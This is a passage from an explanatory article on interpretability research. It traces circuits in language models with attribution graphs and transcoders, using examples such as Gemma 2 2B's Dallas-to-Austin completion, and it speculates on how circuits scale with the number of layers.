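The same model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" (65% confidence). Ameisen and colleagues found two main routes. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features for naming a sport, which raise the scores of "basketball", "football" and others. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

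Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller effect on the other group of features, which suggests that the two routes are parallel. Both groups also have direct edges to the output.

One feature in layer 1 already detects the token pair "Michael Jordan". An 18-layer model can therefore detect a name near the bottom, leaving many layers for possible later steps. The acronym task has a longer chain because the model has to combine letters from several words, not because its network is deeper.

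### Dallas and Austin in 26 layers

A second case is Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to study how the model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". For each feature in the attribution graph, they recorded which words activated it in five related sentences, then grouped features that behaved alike.

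Of the 1,182 initial features, 458 fell into eight groups. Five groups represent the concepts "Dallas", "Texas", "Austin", "capital" and "state". The other three represent getting ready to say "capital", "Texas" or "Austin". As with "DAG", the features represent words in the prompt, an intermediate result and the coming output.

Someone had already annotated a graph for this prompt by hand, naming five groups with 21 features in total. The automatic version has about 22 times as many features, but its completeness is only moderately higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.70. The replacement scores differ more, at 0.53 for the automatic version and 0.30 for the manual one, which means that less than a third of the influence from prompt to output runs entirely through the 21 features. However, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lists the hand-annotated graph under a set of per-layer transcoders, so the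 two versions may differ in more than their grouping.

Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to the same question about a city in each of the other 49 states. They suppressed the features for the original city, state and capital and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, or some combination of these. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the hand-made ones, although they amplified an average of only four features per attempt with the hand-made groups, compared with 96.5 with the automatic ones. It never worked when they mixed up the labels of the hand-made groups.

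These tests allowed attention to change, unlike Anthropic's tests of the acronym circuit. But Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations and strengths for each state and counted the state as a success if any of them worked.

In swaps between all pairs of states at a fixed strength, replacing only the city features produced the target capital in 8.3% of cases, while replacing only the state features did so in 24.1%. Replacing both the state and capital features raised the rate to 43.6%, but replacing the city features as well lowered it to 31.5%. The researchers explain that the city features represent the model's input, while the state and capital features help determine its output.

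### Where Gemma's features sit

Birardi and Paulo give the layers of several features that they chose as clear examples:

| Feature | Subject of the prompt | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| "iPhone" | The founder of the iPhone's maker | 0 |
| "Island", as in Rhode Island | The capital of the state containing Warwick | 3 |
| "Hopper" | The painter of *Nighthawks* | 4 |
| Related to "capital" | The capital of the state containing Wilmington | 7 |
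| Say "founder" | The founder of Oracle Database's maker | 11 |
| Say "capital" | The capital of the state containing Dallas | 20 |

The order resembles that of the acronym circuit, with features for particular words in lower layers and features for saying something in higher layers. But the examples come from different prompts, so they don't form a single circuit. The say-"capital" feature was also only weakly active on the Dallas prompt, at 3.6 compared with a maximum of 63.3 on one of the related sentences.

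The sorting rules also account for some of the pattern. The method labels a feature as "say" something only in layer 7 or above, and it labels features in the lowest four layers as concepts if no earlier rule applies. The table therefore can't show that "say" features never occur at the bottom. It does show that they needn't be near the top, since layer 11 is below the middle of the stack.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, avoided this bias by having a language model group features from their descriptions alone, without giving it their layers. They tested the method on 100 two-hop questions about capitals, using per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. The intermediate answer was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. The method found a group for the intermediate answer in 97 of the 100 graphs. Two of the other three contained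 suitable features that it missed. Turning the group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it.

This is better evidence for a recurring intermediate step than one carefully chosen graph, though a direct route may still contribute.

Patel and colleagues also varied how many features they grouped, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated:

| Features considered | Features placed in a group | Number of groups |
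|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| All, about 585 | 207.5 | 8.3 |

The number of groups rose by only about one when the analysis covered nearly 12 times as many features. Most of the extra features joined existing groups or remained unnamed, so a much larger graph doesn't necessarily have many more steps. In the full graphs, about two-thirds of the features had no named role.

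These graphs kept 70% of node influence, the same share that left just 27 nodes in the graph for the security group's acronym in Anthropic's model. The two cases use different models, prompts and transcoders, and per-layer transcoders don't merge similar features from successive layers.

### A sketch for twenty layers

No published graph establishes what a typical circuit in a 20-layer model looks like, so the following sketch extrapolates from the 18-layer acronym circuit and the Gemma results. It assumes layers numbered 0 to 19 and the same "DAG" prompt.

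| Layers | Likely role |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Features at the word positions recognise "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". |
| 3–14 | Attention heads carry information about the words to the last token, and other features recognise that the text is in an acronym. |
| 15–18 | Features for single letters lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG", in overlapping bands. |
| 17–19 | The last features strengthen "dag" and adjust the scores of other tokens. |

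The boundaries are guesses, except for the start of the "say" features. In Anthropic's model these start at layer 13, about three-quarters of the way up, which corresponds to layer 14 or 15 here. The named chain would have about five links, although the model has more than a million possible paths and could have a serial depth of 1,480.

Each step would probably be spread over several layers. In many models, including Anthropic's, the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with each layer. The model rescales the stream before each read, so information written early becomes weaker unless later layers strengthen it. Several layers may therefore do similar work on "Digital" without completing a new step. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a comparable spread in GPT-2, where different layers store information about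 the neighbours of the same node in a graph.

Some layers, especially in the middle, would have no named role in the chain. Their attention heads can still carry letters to the last token. A cross-layer word feature can also stand in for some of what their MLPs write, which may hide a step.

The three words would supply their letters in parallel, and direct edges would raise the score of "dag" while the longer chain was still combining letters. A diagram with one box per layer would show the wrong order and number of steps.

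### The same task in forty layers

Suppose another model has 40 layers, numbered 0 to 39, and is otherwise as similar as possible. If it learns the same method, it should have the same groups in the same order. It would still have to recognise the words, bring their initials together and choose "dag". Suppressing "Digital" should still weaken "say DA_", and the longest named route should still have about five links.

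The layers involved should change. If "say" features begin at layer 15 in the 20-layer model, there are three simple possibilities for the deeper one:

- They begin at layer 15 again, and the extra layers come afterwards.
- They begin at about layer 31, because the whole circuit stretches.
- They begin at layer 35, because these features need a fixed number of layers before the output.

The few known positions slightly favour stretching. The "say" features for the acronym start four layers below the top of an 18-layer stack, and Gemma's say-"capital" feature is five below the top of a 26-layer one. In Goodfire's 12-layer example, the strongest feature for a later year is three layers below the top. The distance from the top grows with layer count, while the relative height stays between 73% and 80%. But the tasks differ, two of the three positions come from single features, and Gemma's say-"founder"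 feature is much lower. Stretching also fits the earlier comparison of two Qwen models, in which layers at the same relative height matched best.

A per-layer graph would probably contain more nodes, since more layers could strengthen each concept, while a cross-layer graph might hardly grow. Neither result alone would show whether the model had gained a step.

The deeper model might also have more precise features. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of addition features in the 18-layer model and the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the smaller model's were less precise. The smaller model answered 98.6% of the two-digit problems correctly, and Haiku answered all of them. This supports the idea that a method can persist in a larger model, but it doesn't show what extra layers do, because the two models differ in much more than depth.

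A clean test would be to train a 20-layer and a 40-layer model of the same width on the same text, then fit both types of transcoder to each, with similar replacement scores. Using a hundred invented names would make it unlikely that the models had memorised the acronyms. Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours, but Patel and colleagues' method costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph. The method also doesn't use layer information, so it wouldn't build the expected order into the groups. However, its arithmetic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, so someone would have to check that it separates "say _A" from "say DA_".

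The experimenter could then record which layers each group of features is in and repeat the layer sweep. If the circuit stretches, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" should start to shrink at around layer 31 instead of layer 15. Replacing the "Digital" features with "Marine" features should change the answer to "MAG" in both models. These swaps should let attention patterns change, because part of the circuit may work by changing which tokens the heads attend to.

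Researchers can already make a rougher comparison with the open tools Anthropic released in May 2025, which let users trace circuits and change feature values. The tools initially supported Gemma 2 2B and the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, and researchers have since added the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. These models also differ in training data and width, so a difference between their circuits couldn't be attributed to layer count.

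An extra group of features in the deeper model would count as a new step only if it represented a new intermediate result and cutting its connection to later groups disrupted the chain. If the deeper model went straight from the three words to "say DAG", with no separate "say DA_" stage even in a per-layer graph, its circuit would be shorter even though the model has twice as many layers.
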